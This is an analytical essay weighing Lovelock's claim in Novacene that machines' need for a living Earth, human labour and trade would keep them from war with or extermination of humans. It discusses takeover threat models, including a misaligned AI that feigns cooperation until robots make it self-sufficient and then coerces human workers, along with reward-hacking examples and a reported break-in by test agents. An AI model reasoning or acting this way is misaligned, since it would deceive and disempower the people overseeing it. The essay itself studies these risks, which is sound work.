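# Would machines' self-interest prevent human–machine war or human extinction?

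## What is claimed, and what ruling out war would require

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life), argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines will soon outstrip people but will not go to war with them. He thought the two sides would need each other because the machines would have to live on the same warming planet, which living things help to cool. His claim is one answer to the wider question of whether machines' own interests would be enough to prevent a human–machine war or human extinction.

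Lovelock used "cyborgs" to mean self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, and he expected them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, a magazine excerpt from his book, Lovelock (2020) predicted that there would be no war between people and cyborgs "because we need each other. Gaia will keep the peace." In interviews he appealed more to the cyborgs' self-interest. He said in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* that cyborgs will soon find working with people much better than trying to have a war, and in Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that "in their own interests" they will have to help keep the planet cool.

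The argument doesn't depend on the machines being kind. This makes it attractive, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine has good values, and if mutual need keeps the peace, perhaps nobody has to. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of the same hope among economists, legal scholars and the heads of AI companies, though most of them are thinking of human work or the law rather than the climate.

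### Interests, war, disempowerment, extinction

A machine's self-interest is whatever helps it achieve its goals. The term doesn't imply that the machine has feelings or is selfish. A system whose only goal is to cure malaria has an interest in laboratories, electricity and staying switched on. Saying that a machine has goals also doesn't require a view about machine minds. Mohseni infers AI systems' preferences from what they reliably do. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take a similar approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), where having goals means only that a system's actions tend to bring about some states of the world and not others.

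A machine is misaligned when its goals differ from those that its makers, or people in general, want it to have. Misalignment doesn't require malice. Developers give a system its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, so the system may learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. Salib and Goldstein recall a program that learned to steer a boat in the video game CoastRunners. It earned reward for hitting objects along the course, so it circled a small lagoon, hitting the same few objects, and never finished the race. Another system learned to gather apples and shields in a world full of monsters, and kept gathering shields in a world without monsters. Lovelock's argument matters mainly for misaligned machines, because if machines wanted what people want, peace would not depend on the climate.

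Human–machine war is large-scale, sustained, violent conflict between humans and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Goldstein uses a similar definition in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where the machine side can be a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical agents, or something like a government of different ones. A war between two countries that both use AI weapons does not count as human–machine war, because both sides are pursuing human goals. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is the death of all humans.

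These come apart. Suppose that AI systems seize the ports and power stations of a weak state, hold them for two years against its army, and lose. That is a war, and at the end of it people are still in charge. Now suppose that nobody fires a shot, but governments and firms hand one decision after another to AI systems until no one is able to take the decisions back. Mohseni reports an argument along these lines by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors: states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation ends that reliance. People could live in comfort under such an arrangement for centuries and still have no say in their own future. Extinction, for its part, might come from an engineered virus that kills everyone within weeks, with humans running their own affairs almost to the last day and no fighting that deserves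 the name of war. (The dead decide nothing, so extinction does bring disempowerment with it in a trivial sense. But no machine need have taken control beforehand.)

Lovelock himself expected humans to lose control quietly. He wrote that people will no more be the masters of the cyborgs than a pet is in charge of its owner, and that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* summarised his forecast as machines having an incentive to conserve humans, though possibly as pets and playthings. Even if his argument succeeds completely, it would show only that there will be peace and that humans will survive, not that they will go on deciding anything.

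### Low, moderate and high power

How much work self-interest has to do depends on how strong the machine is. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how they would fare in a contest with humanity. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however badly its goals clash with theirs. The article's example is GPT-4, which its owners could switch off at once. (Whether every system of 2026 belongs in this class is less clear. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards.)

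A moderate-power system has roughly human-level abilities, give or take a wide margin. It has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but runs a real risk of being destroyed if it tries. It could have that chance without being smarter than a person, because software can copy itself and work around the clock. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

Whether self-interest would prevent war depends on how powerful the machine is. People are safe from a low-power system whatever its interests are. At moderate power, its interests start to matter, because it might lose everything in a war, and even a victory would end whatever it was gaining from trade with people. At high power, both considerations fade. Goldstein compares the case to people stepping on ant-hills. As the gap in power grows, the machine's losses from conflict shrink towards nothing, and theories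 about how rivals bargain stop applying.

High power in this sense is a demanding standard. Salib and Goldstein point out that to ignore the losses war would bring, a machine would need weapons that it can make cheaply, that kill people while leaving the world's resources intact, and that act too fast for the losing side to burn those resources out of spite. A machine far more intelligent than any human might fall short of that, and might still gain by leaving some of the work to people. But a machine would prefer war if war were worth more to it than peace, even if it would lose something by fighting. Salib and Goldstein use this comparison themselves, and a machine could reach that point well short of omnipotence.

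Lovelock's cyborgs, a million times more intelligent than people, presumably belong near the top of the scale. Lovelock conceded that were it not for Gaia, they would "in no time be our masters". Fear of losing a war can hardly restrain such beings, so his argument depends almost entirely on need.

### Unlikely, irrational, ruled out

"The machines would not exterminate us" can mean that extermination is unlikely, that it would be irrational (a poor way for the machines to get what they want), or that it is ruled out. People who discuss the subject, including Lovelock, often slide from one meaning to another. His comments to Discover about war and cooperation concern what would be rational for a cyborg. In the book, he predicts without exception that we "shall not descend" into war, but the reasons he offers support only a weaker claim.

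Calling an event unlikely does not rule it out, and the event may become likely given enough opportunities. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic war between humans and machines were 1% each year, independent of other years. A prediction of peace for the coming year would nearly always be right, but the chance of at least one such war within a century would be about 63%. Goldstein correctly observes that most conflicts do not end in war. This is a claim about odds, however, and he goes on to argue that the usual causes of peace may be missing between humans and machines.

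Showing that war would be irrational does not rule it out. A machine may misjudge its chances. There may also be many machines, and one with an unusual goal or poor judgement could start a war even if war would be foolish for all the others. Two sides that make no mistakes can also end up fighting. Salib and Goldstein argue that, under present law, humans and moderate-power machines are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would gain from peace. (In their model, "attack" includes humans switching a machine off or retraining it, and a machine using any means to stop people from pursuing their own goals.) They hope that legal reform could change the game so that peace is the best reply to peace. Attack would still be the best reply to attack, so a side that expected an attack would have good reason to strike.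 A war that began this way would be a disaster for everyone, even though neither side had reasoned badly. Political scientists who study war between states explain such disasters with the bargaining model.

Conversely, extermination can be rational for a machine but still unlikely, because the machine is too weak to attempt it. This is roughly why low-power systems are reassuring, but only while they remain low-power.

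### When a need would protect people

Consider a carmaker that buys a particular valve from a family workshop with forty employees. The carmaker cannot build cars without the valve, and the owners of the workshop may feel secure for that reason. Are they? It depends on several things besides the carmaker's need, and the same things matter for people who hope that a machine's need will protect them. The need would do so under four conditions:

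1. The machine needs something in order to achieve its goals.
2. Only living humans can supply it.
3. The need lasts.
4. Taking the supply, or forcing people to provide it, costs the machine more than leaving them free.

The list spells out the steps between "they need us" and "we are safe", to test the argument against. It is neither Lovelock's nor a research finding.

If the carmaker switches to electric motors, which have no such valve, it no longer needs the workshop. That alone does no violence to the owners. Mohseni cites Barnett (2024) for the parallel point that an AI system that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. But indifference gives the owners little protection if the carmaker wants the land under the workshop.

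The carmaker may still need valves but not this workshop, if a rival firm can make them just as well. Lovelock's argument has the same gap, since a machine that needs a living planet does not obviously need the people on it. The need may also be temporary. If the workshop holds a patent with five years to run, the carmaker may need it only until the patent expires. Lovelock wrote that the cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least", which leaves open the possibility that they will later stop needing it. Mohseni notes that partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

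The fourth condition is the easiest to forget, but it is the only one that gives a machine a reason to leave its suppliers free as well as alive, which is all the first three secure where they hold. The carmaker could buy the workshop, keep the twelve employees who understand the process and dismiss the other twenty-eight. Or it could threaten to ruin the owners unless they sell at cost. The valves would arrive on time either way, but the workshop's importance would not have protected the owners' independence or most of the jobs. A machine that needs human work likewise needs only as many humans as the work requires, which may be a small fraction of eight billion, and it needs them only on whatever terms take the fewest resources.

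Mohseni observes that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners in nature are not balanced partnerships. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, live on inside their hosts, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control. Farm animals are numerous, but farmers decide which of them breed.

Mohseni has also modelled part of this mathematically. In the model, the world's resources total 1. Humans receive a share *x*, and an AI that cares nothing for people receives the remaining 1 − *x*. As long as humans get at least a minimum share *m*, enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI works at full productivity and produces *κ*(1 − *x*), where *κ* is its capability. If it takes everything, its productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of the full rate, and it produces *θκ*. So *θ* measures how independent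 of humans the AI is, from 0 if it can produce nothing without them to 1 if it is just as productive without them.

Sharing is better for the AI than taking everything when *κ*(1 − *x*) is greater than *θκ*, which simplifies to 1 − *x* being greater than *θ*. Humans need more than some share *h* to be better off than they were before AI. A division that is good for both sides therefore exists only if *θ* is less than 1 minus the larger of *m* and *h*. If *h* is 0.3 and *m* is smaller, there is room for a deal as long as the AI, alone with all the world's resources, would produce less than 70% of what it could produce from them at full productivity. Because the AI's capability, *κ*, cancels out, a highly capable AI that depends on people is safer in this part of the model than a less capable one that does not.

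The inequality implies that a good division exists, but not that the AI will agree to one. If a breakdown of relations would hurt people badly enough, they may accept a peaceful bargain that leaves them worse off than before there was any AI. This is another form of the worry behind the fourth condition.

An AI could be restrained by its need for people and also by the damage they could do, and the model allows for both kinds of leverage. Suppose that in a conflict people could destroy a fraction *γ* of what the AI would produce with all the resources at full productivity. If the AI no longer needs people at all, *γ* must be greater than *h* for there to be a division that leaves humans better off than before and that the AI prefers to conflict. With *h* at 0.3, people would have to be able to destroy more than 30% of that output, and any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction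 as the AI grows more productive. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage decline as AI becomes more capable. He defends this assumption but does not derive it from the model, and he grants that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence on people need not end.

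## Do machines need the living Earth? Lovelock's argument

Lovelock argued that intelligent machines will depend on organic life, including people, to keep the Earth cool. Fisk (2019), in *James Lovelock at 100*, reprinted the passage of *Novacene* that makes this argument most fully. The Sun gives off more heat as it ages, but the Earth has stayed habitable because plants on land and in the sea draw carbon dioxide, a gas that traps heat, out of the air. Machines living on Earth could not survive either if it grew much hotter than about 50 °C, so they will want to keep it cool. They will see that organic life is the available means of doing so and will preserve it, keeping humans "as collaborators". Lovelock concluded that a war with the machines, or extermination by them, is "highly unlikely".

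In the same passage, Lovelock suggested that once the cyborgs no longer need organic life, they might ask why they should stay on Earth, where oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is far too much water. He thought that organic Gaia would probably die eventually, and that the cyborgs would not grieve for humans any more than people grieve for their ancestor species. In *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell describes possible replacements for organic life, such as photovoltaic "plants" that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Without green plants, oxygen levels would plummet and people would die. Lovelock's prediction of peace therefore applies only to the early period, while the cyborgs still need organic life.

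### How daisies can hold a temperature steady

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s, and many biologists scoffed at it. Wood, Ackland and colleagues recount in *Daisyworld* (2008) that early critics, including Richard Dawkins, objected that organisms could not regulate a planet without foresight or planning. Lovelock answered with a model of an imaginary planet and worked out its equations with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson.

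Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave the planet no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two kinds of plant, black daisies and white daisies. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and cannot grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C. In between, their growth rate is

*β* = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − *T*)²

where *T* is the temperature at the spot where the daisy stands. White daisies reflect 75% of the light that falls on them, bare ground 50% and black daisies 25%. Black daisies are therefore warmer than their surroundings, and they warm the planet as they spread. White daisies are cooler, and cool it.

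While the planet's star is faint, black daisies do better, and they warm the planet as they spread. As the star brightens, they begin to overheat, white daisies take over the ground, and the planet reflects more light. No daisy aims at a temperature, but as long as both kinds survive, their temperatures settle at fixed values. The two kinds compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so they can coexist only if they also grow at the same rate. Because the growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5 °C, black daisies must then be as far above that temperature as white daisies are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's numbers, the black ones settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, and changes in the star's brightness alter only the areas they cover.

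According to Wood and colleagues, both kinds of daisy survive while the star's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. Their equations imply that a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 °C to about 52 °C over that range. With daisies, the planet's average temperature falls from about 26 °C to about 20 °C. When the star becomes too bright even for white daisies, they die out and stop regulating the temperature, which jumps. The star would then have to dim well below that point before daisies could grow again.

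Watson and Lovelock also tried to make their model fail by letting white clouds form above the black daisies, so that these daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies went extinct, but the temperature stayed stable because growth slows on both sides of the optimum temperature. Whether life warms or cools the planet, the temperature ends up in a range where more life means slower growth, which weakens the warming or cooling.

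Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling the Earth, and called the extrapolation "rather tenuous". They did sketch a similar process on Earth, in which warmth increases biological activity, living things take more carbon dioxide out of the air, and the planet cools. But Wood and colleagues point out that Daisyworld is a special case, because each daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction. This is uncommon in nature, and other modellers have built Daisyworlds in which life disrupts or destroys the regulation. Real feedbacks can also make warming worse. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock gives the example of methane escaping from thawing permafrost. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes research into when a planet like the Earth will have stabilising "Gaian" feedbacks and when it will have fragile or even self-destructive "Medean" ones.

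Watson himself later moved away from the strong form of the theory. According to a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, he proposed instead that complex life would not have evolved on Earth if the climate had not stayed regulated over long periods. Anyone able to study the record will therefore find a stable climate, even if the stability owed a good deal to luck. If luck did play a large part, Lovelock's prediction is weaker, because the living Earth is a less dependable cooling system than he believed and a prudent machine would have more reason to build its own.

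In reply, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats Daisyworld's albedo, the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, as a feature that selection builds up over time, because life that produces an unfavourable albedo limits its own growth. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which the daisies regulate the temperature. *Observational evidence that a Gaia-type feedback control system with proportional-integral-derivative characteristics* (2018) reports direct, statistically significant evidence that a Gaia-type feedback system is moderating the temperature of the atmosphere today.

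A better reply on Lovelock's behalf, though, is that his argument about machines doesn't need the strong theory. It requires only that the Earth be cooler with life than without it. Wood and colleagues say that the major influence of living things on climate is no longer controversial. Machines that wanted a stable climate would also have a short-term reason to leave the forests alone. Plants and soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the air does, and if the world's vegetation died, much of that carbon would enter the air within decades or centuries.

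### How fast the Sun brightens

A planet's temperature settles where the sunlight it absorbs equals the heat it radiates into space:

*S*(1 − *a*)/4 = *σT*⁴

Here *S* is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,368 watts per square metre, and *a* is the albedo, about 0.3 for the Earth. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. The 4 is there because the Earth intercepts light as a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the disc's area. The result is 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual surface averages about 15 °C because greenhouse gases hold heat in.

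Because *T* depends on the fourth root of *S*, a 1% brighter Sun raises *T* by only about a quarter of 1%, or roughly 0.6 °C. Feedbacks would perhaps double or triple this warming, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

Lovelock, quoted in the London Review of Books, says the Sun has brightened by 20% over the last 3.5 billion years, an average of 1% in about 180 million years. The Sun brightens faster as it ages, and a common estimate for its present rate is 1% in about 100 million years. People have already warmed the Earth by more than 0.6 °C in a century and a half.

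A timescale of a hundred million years is a strange basis for peace between humans and machines. Lovelock expected cyborgs to think some 10,000 times faster than people, so that period would seem to them like a trillion years. He acknowledged this problem, telling Discover that they may not worry about so distant a future. He pictured cyborgs as a new kingdom of life, produced by Darwinian evolution, that would care about their survival as living things do. But a machine's goals can be limited to a much shorter period. The Sun's output millions of years from now is irrelevant to a system whose only goal is to cure malaria.

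Lovelock had a reason for keeping the planet cool now. In *Gaia's Fever* he compares the Earth to a 99-year-old person. An asteroid or an enormous volcanic eruption might stop living things from drawing down carbon dioxide, and a planet that was already warm would be closer to runaway heating. Daisyworld's sudden collapse illustrates this risk. But he also mentions a rock about a kilometre across that struck the South Pacific some 2 million years ago and left almost no sign of long-term damage to the living world. Disasters big enough to matter are very rare, and machines could work on deflecting asteroids instead of keeping the planet cool.

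### What heat would do to machines

Lovelock called it a "remarkable chance" that organic and electronic life have almost the same upper temperature limit on Earth, close to 50 °C. Electronics themselves can work at higher temperatures. Manufacturers commonly rate commercial chips for surroundings of up to 70 °C, industrial ones for 85 °C and military ones for 125 °C. Lovelock knew that electronics are tougher than people, and guessed that electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200 °C.

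In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock sets the limit at 47 °C because of the oceans. If the sea surface warmed to somewhere in the forties, he explains, evaporation would add water vapour to the air, the vapour would trap more heat, and the heat would evaporate more water. On the way to becoming like Venus, the Earth would probably pass through a period when the air at the surface was supercritical steam, a state between liquid and gas that dissolves rock. A chip's temperature rating would be of little use in those conditions, so the relevant limit is the planet's, which is lower than the hardware's.

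Even so, machines and humans would not want quite the same climate. Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would reach anywhere near 47 °C in the imaginable future, though he suspected that an average of 30 °C might be a tipping point. If he was right about 30 °C and the machines let the average rise from 15 °C to 25 °C, they would need more cooling, while people would face failed harvests and lethal summers across much of the inhabited world. Both sides would share an interest in avoiding runaway warming, but a wide range of climates short of that would suit machines well enough and be dreadful for humans.

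The exact limit is doubtful as well. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a study of how long the biosphere will last. The study sets the upper limit for land plants at 65 °C, because one grass survives at that temperature in geothermal soil, and suggests that complex life on land may last until a runaway greenhouse begins. *Novacene* has no references, so readers cannot check the sources of its 47 °C and 50 °C figures.

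The limit applies to an ocean planet with air, and UnHerd's review of the book raises the more radical objection that machines as powerful as Lovelock's might have no reason to keep Earth that way. They might remove the atmosphere, or turn the whole planet into memory banks and processors. This assumes no more power than Lovelock gives his cyborgs.

### Cooling without people

Suppose Lovelock is right, and machines will depend on a living planet for as long as they exist. What use would they have for people?

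If life regulates the climate, it did so for more than 3 billion years before our species appeared some 300,000 years ago. The organisms responsible are mostly plants and small organisms such as algae. As evidence that life removes carbon dioxide from the air, Lovelock cites the chalk of Beachy Head in Sussex, which consists of the shells of coccolithophores, single-celled algae that lived near the surface of the sea. A reviewer in the London Review of Books adds the fungi on tree roots, which affect how much carbon dioxide the trees absorb, and the great whales, whose droppings fertilise plankton. The reviewer finds it "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia. Mustoe, in *Book review of Novacene*, makes the same objection from an ecologist's perspective. He thinks that animals matter more to the climate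 than Lovelock allowed, but that an established AI could keep the system steady by letting animals other than humans thrive.

Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who helped Lovelock finish *Novacene*, comes close to conceding that machines' need for a living Earth would not protect people. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, a profile in which he otherwise admires the book, he sums up an article that Lovelock co-wrote in 1975: "Without us, Gaia would carry on; without Gaia, we would be extinct."

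Lovelock told Science Focus that the plant kingdom has to be there to capture sunlight, and that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But his cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence themselves, so they would have little reason to want our help in planning the planet's climate. Appleyard quotes him as saying that the cyborgs would maintain and tolerate us "because of the useful things we do", but Lovelock doesn't name anything we do for the climate that a cyborg or a tree could not.

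Lovelock's premise gives machines as much a motive for coercion as for peace, because people are currently heating the planet. Lovelock blamed fossil fuels for about half of the rise in carbon dioxide since the last ice age, and told Discover that part of the problem is that there are too many of us. A machine that cared only about keeping the Earth cool would therefore have some reason to reduce the number of humans, or at least to take control of their power stations. It might well choose to take the power stations, since stopping emissions doesn't require killing anyone, and people may yet stop them on their own.

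One might defend Lovelock by arguing that the biosphere is so complicated that a machine that did not fully understand it might hesitate to remove any part, in case that part mattered. This is a sensible argument for keeping obscure plankton, but a weaker one for keeping humans, because the Earth ran for billions of years without them.

If machines needed living things, that would at least affect how they fought. They would have reason to avoid a war that burned forests or poisoned the sea, which probably rules out the more destructive uses of nuclear weapons. But this reason would not apply to an engineered virus that infected only people.

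### Mirrors and other planets

The machines might not keep needing plants and plankton either. Lovelock suggested to Science Focus that the cyborgs could put up mirrors, and thought such projects would be well within their capability. In Powell's account, Lovelock's idea is that the mirrors would cover large areas of the Earth's surface.

To cancel a 1% rise in sunlight, the Earth's albedo would have to increase from 0.300 to about 0.307. If each square metre of mirror reflected an additional 40% of the incoming sunlight back into space compared with the ground beneath it, the mirrors would have to cover about 1.75% of the planet. That is some 9 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the United States. This would be a huge project for people, who would have trouble finding the land, but machines would have a hundred million years to finish it.

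Mirrors do not take carbon dioxide out of the air, so they would replace only part of what living things do. If the plants died and the gas built up, the machines would have to reflect more and more light or remove the carbon chemically. Living things also repair and reproduce themselves without any work from the machines. The Economist, reading *Novacene*, took Lovelock to mean that the cyborgs would preserve organic life and use other methods of cooling as well, which is a reasonable guess about the early stages. But the machines would then have reason to keep the plants only while doing so took fewer resources than the alternative, and forests occupy land that could hold solar panels. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* points to the page on which Lovelock wonders whether electronic light collectors might take over from photosynthesis, which would leave less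 oxygen in the air.

Lovelock gave two different answers about whether the machines might leave the Earth. In the book he imagines that they may decide to move to Mars, but he told Science Focus that nowhere in the solar system would be better for them than the Earth, and that Mars certainly would not. His complaints about Mars are mostly about its effects on people. He remarked that would-be colonists would do better to build their prison cells on the Antarctic ice cap, where they could at least breathe the air, but breathable air would not attract machines that find oxygen a nuisance. He also thought that long journeys would bore a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, though such a mind could presumably switch itself off until it arrived.

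A machine that can leave the Earth and get its energy and materials elsewhere has less reason to fight humans over the planet, but also less reason to look after it or to avoid damaging it in a fight. Leaving would take a lot of resources, and the Earth's metals and power stations are already here, so even machines that meant to leave would probably use a good deal of the planet first.

### The four conditions

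The first of the four conditions under which a need would protect people is that the machine needs something to achieve its goals. Lovelock's argument meets this condition for machines that have to remain on Earth for a long time, because they need the planet not to become like Venus. It may not meet the condition for a machine with a short-term goal.

Lovelock's argument fails the second condition, that only living humans can supply what the machine needs. Even if Gaia theory is correct, he showed at most that machines need a biosphere, and a biosphere can exist without humans. His argument therefore doesn't show that self-interest would lead machines to protect people. If machines depend on humans in particular, it must be for another reason, such as the work that people do in mines, factories and power stations.

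Lovelock himself gave the strongest reason to doubt the third condition, that the need lasts, because he expected organic Gaia to die. He was also vague about the timing. Powell reports that the Novacene could last about a billion years, but in Appleyard's profile Lovelock gives it about a century, because a world run by cyborgs would change so quickly. A century of safety would be valuable, but it would not secure a lasting peace between humans and machines.

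The fourth condition was that the machine must benefit more from leaving people free than from controlling them by force. The climate argument is irrelevant to this condition, because trees absorb as much carbon dioxide whether the people who tend them are free or under guard.

People might still benefit by accident. As long as machines kept the Earth green for their own reasons, the air would stay breathable and some of the land habitable. This would protect people from environmental collapse, but not from the machines themselves.

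## Do machines need human work and trade?

Machines depend on human work. People mine the quartz for silicon, run the factories that make chips, build the power stations and replace worn-out parts. If everyone died tomorrow, the electricity would soon fail and the data centres would stop, so an AI system that killed everyone would also be shutting itself down.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a way of telling when this dependence ends in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI will be self-sufficient, in her sense, if every human could drop dead and the AI systems would still go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. At first they might fit more copies onto their existing chips by making their software more efficient. Later they would have to operate robots that dig quartz, etch chips, put up buildings and look after the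 power grid. Cotra points out that machines would need to get this far before they killed the last person, or they would die too. In 2025, researchers from the think tank RAND, writing in Scientific American, put the ability to carry on without people on a list of four things that an AI would need to wipe out humanity. (The others were a goal of causing extinction, control of physical systems such as nuclear weapons, and the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing.)

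In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that the machines depend on tens of millions of people, roughly 1% of humanity or less. She is asking how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, so the figure should already include the farmers and doctors who keep the miners and technicians at work. The need for labour therefore gives any particular person little protection. It does give the machines a reason to avoid weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as an engineered pandemic, unless they could protect the workers they needed.

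### What robots cannot yet do

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is fifty years.

They disagree largely about robots' bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Lee blames the hardware. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body heals when it is cut and can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth having. He also recalls visiting Starship, a company that makes pavement delivery robots, six years ago, when the robots worked well and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't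 everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough.

Cotra thinks robots lack good minds more than good bodies. Binder (2026) gives some evidence for this view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Human-operated machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and now perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable. AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

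This is good evidence that a clumsy hand under intelligent control can do skilled work. It does less to answer Lee's point about wear and repair, because the constant attention a surgical robot can get in a hospital would be impractical for robots in a copper mine.

Lee's other doubt concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by designing tiny, partly biological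 machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, and Lee expects that doing so could take decades.

### How fast a machine economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow once AI could do all human work, including physical work. He uses the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He finds that if the economy reinvested all its output in expanding its stock of factories and machines, output would double about once a year.

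The present economy grows far more slowly than one with robot workers could, because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Building many more factories would make little sense without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that limit. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

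Estimated growth remains fast under less favorable assumptions. In his longer calculation, *The AI industrial explosion*, the economy still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories run no harder than they do now. Building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the world's oil, but switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth without stopping it. Earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), are similar. Growth would be slower while the machine economy is being built. In Binder's model of this transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

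These figures are estimates of how fast a machine economy could grow once robots can do everything, so they don't help to decide between Cotra and Lee. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead project past automation forward. In their model, the tasks in production are "weak links", each of which can hold back all the others, just as a car factory with unlimited paint but no engines makes no cars. Automation speeds up growth in the model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and only 19% higher by 2060. They warn that the numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work had been automated.

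Binder replies that a few tasks that still needed people would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twenty-fold before it needed more people. This is right if the freed workers can learn the remaining task and live near it. Lee would expect this to be a problem, since someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck.

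Human work may become more valuable before it becomes less valuable. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cognitive workers' wages fall 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have. In one of Jones and Tonetti's projections, people go on doing a small set of tasks for ever, and labour's share of national income eventually rises to 100%. If people were free to refuse those tasks, anyone who could do them would be rich.

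### A need with an end date

A machine that expects to become self-sufficient has a good reason not to attack yet. Suppose that in peacetime it gets 70% of what it could produce if it had all the world's resources and human help. If it seized everything today, most factories would stop and it might produce 5%. If it waited fifteen years, until robots could run the mines and power stations, it might produce 90%. It would lose by attacking today but gain by attacking in fifteen years, unless the damage from the war outweighed the extra 20 percentage points.

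In the meantime, the machine might hardly have to do anything suspicious. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this will be faster and cheaper. A misaligned system could just help its owners build the robots they want. It would behave like a system that intended to cooperate permanently, so years of peaceful trade would be poor evidence that the peace would continue once the machine no longer needed people.

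Waiting is also risky for the machine, since people might replace or retrain it before it is ready. It could therefore take control early and keep the workers it needs. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical jobs. In the debate, she and Lee imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them. These workers wouldn't need much training, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

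The fewer people the machines need, the easier coercion becomes. Tens of millions of workers spread across the world could organise, strike and sabotage. Cotra observes that if the machines needed only a few thousand, they could rely on people who were under threat or willing to help. The machines would still need human work, but that need would give almost no one any leverage.

### Trading with a better worker

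The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to think that machines might keep employing people even if they could do without them. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less other output to make it than a trading partner would, even if the partner is better at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or do 50 repairs, and a person can make 1 chip or do 2 repairs. The machine is better at both jobs. But the machine could make 2 chips in the time it needs for one repair, while the person could make only half a chip in the time they need for one. Both therefore gain if the machine gives the person between half a chip and 2 chips for each repair.

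Say they settle on a price of 1 chip per repair. In an hour, the person does 2 repairs and earns 2 chips, which is 1 more than they could have made in that time. The machine pays 2 chips but saves the 2.4 minutes the repairs would have taken it. It can make 4 chips in that time, so it gains 2.

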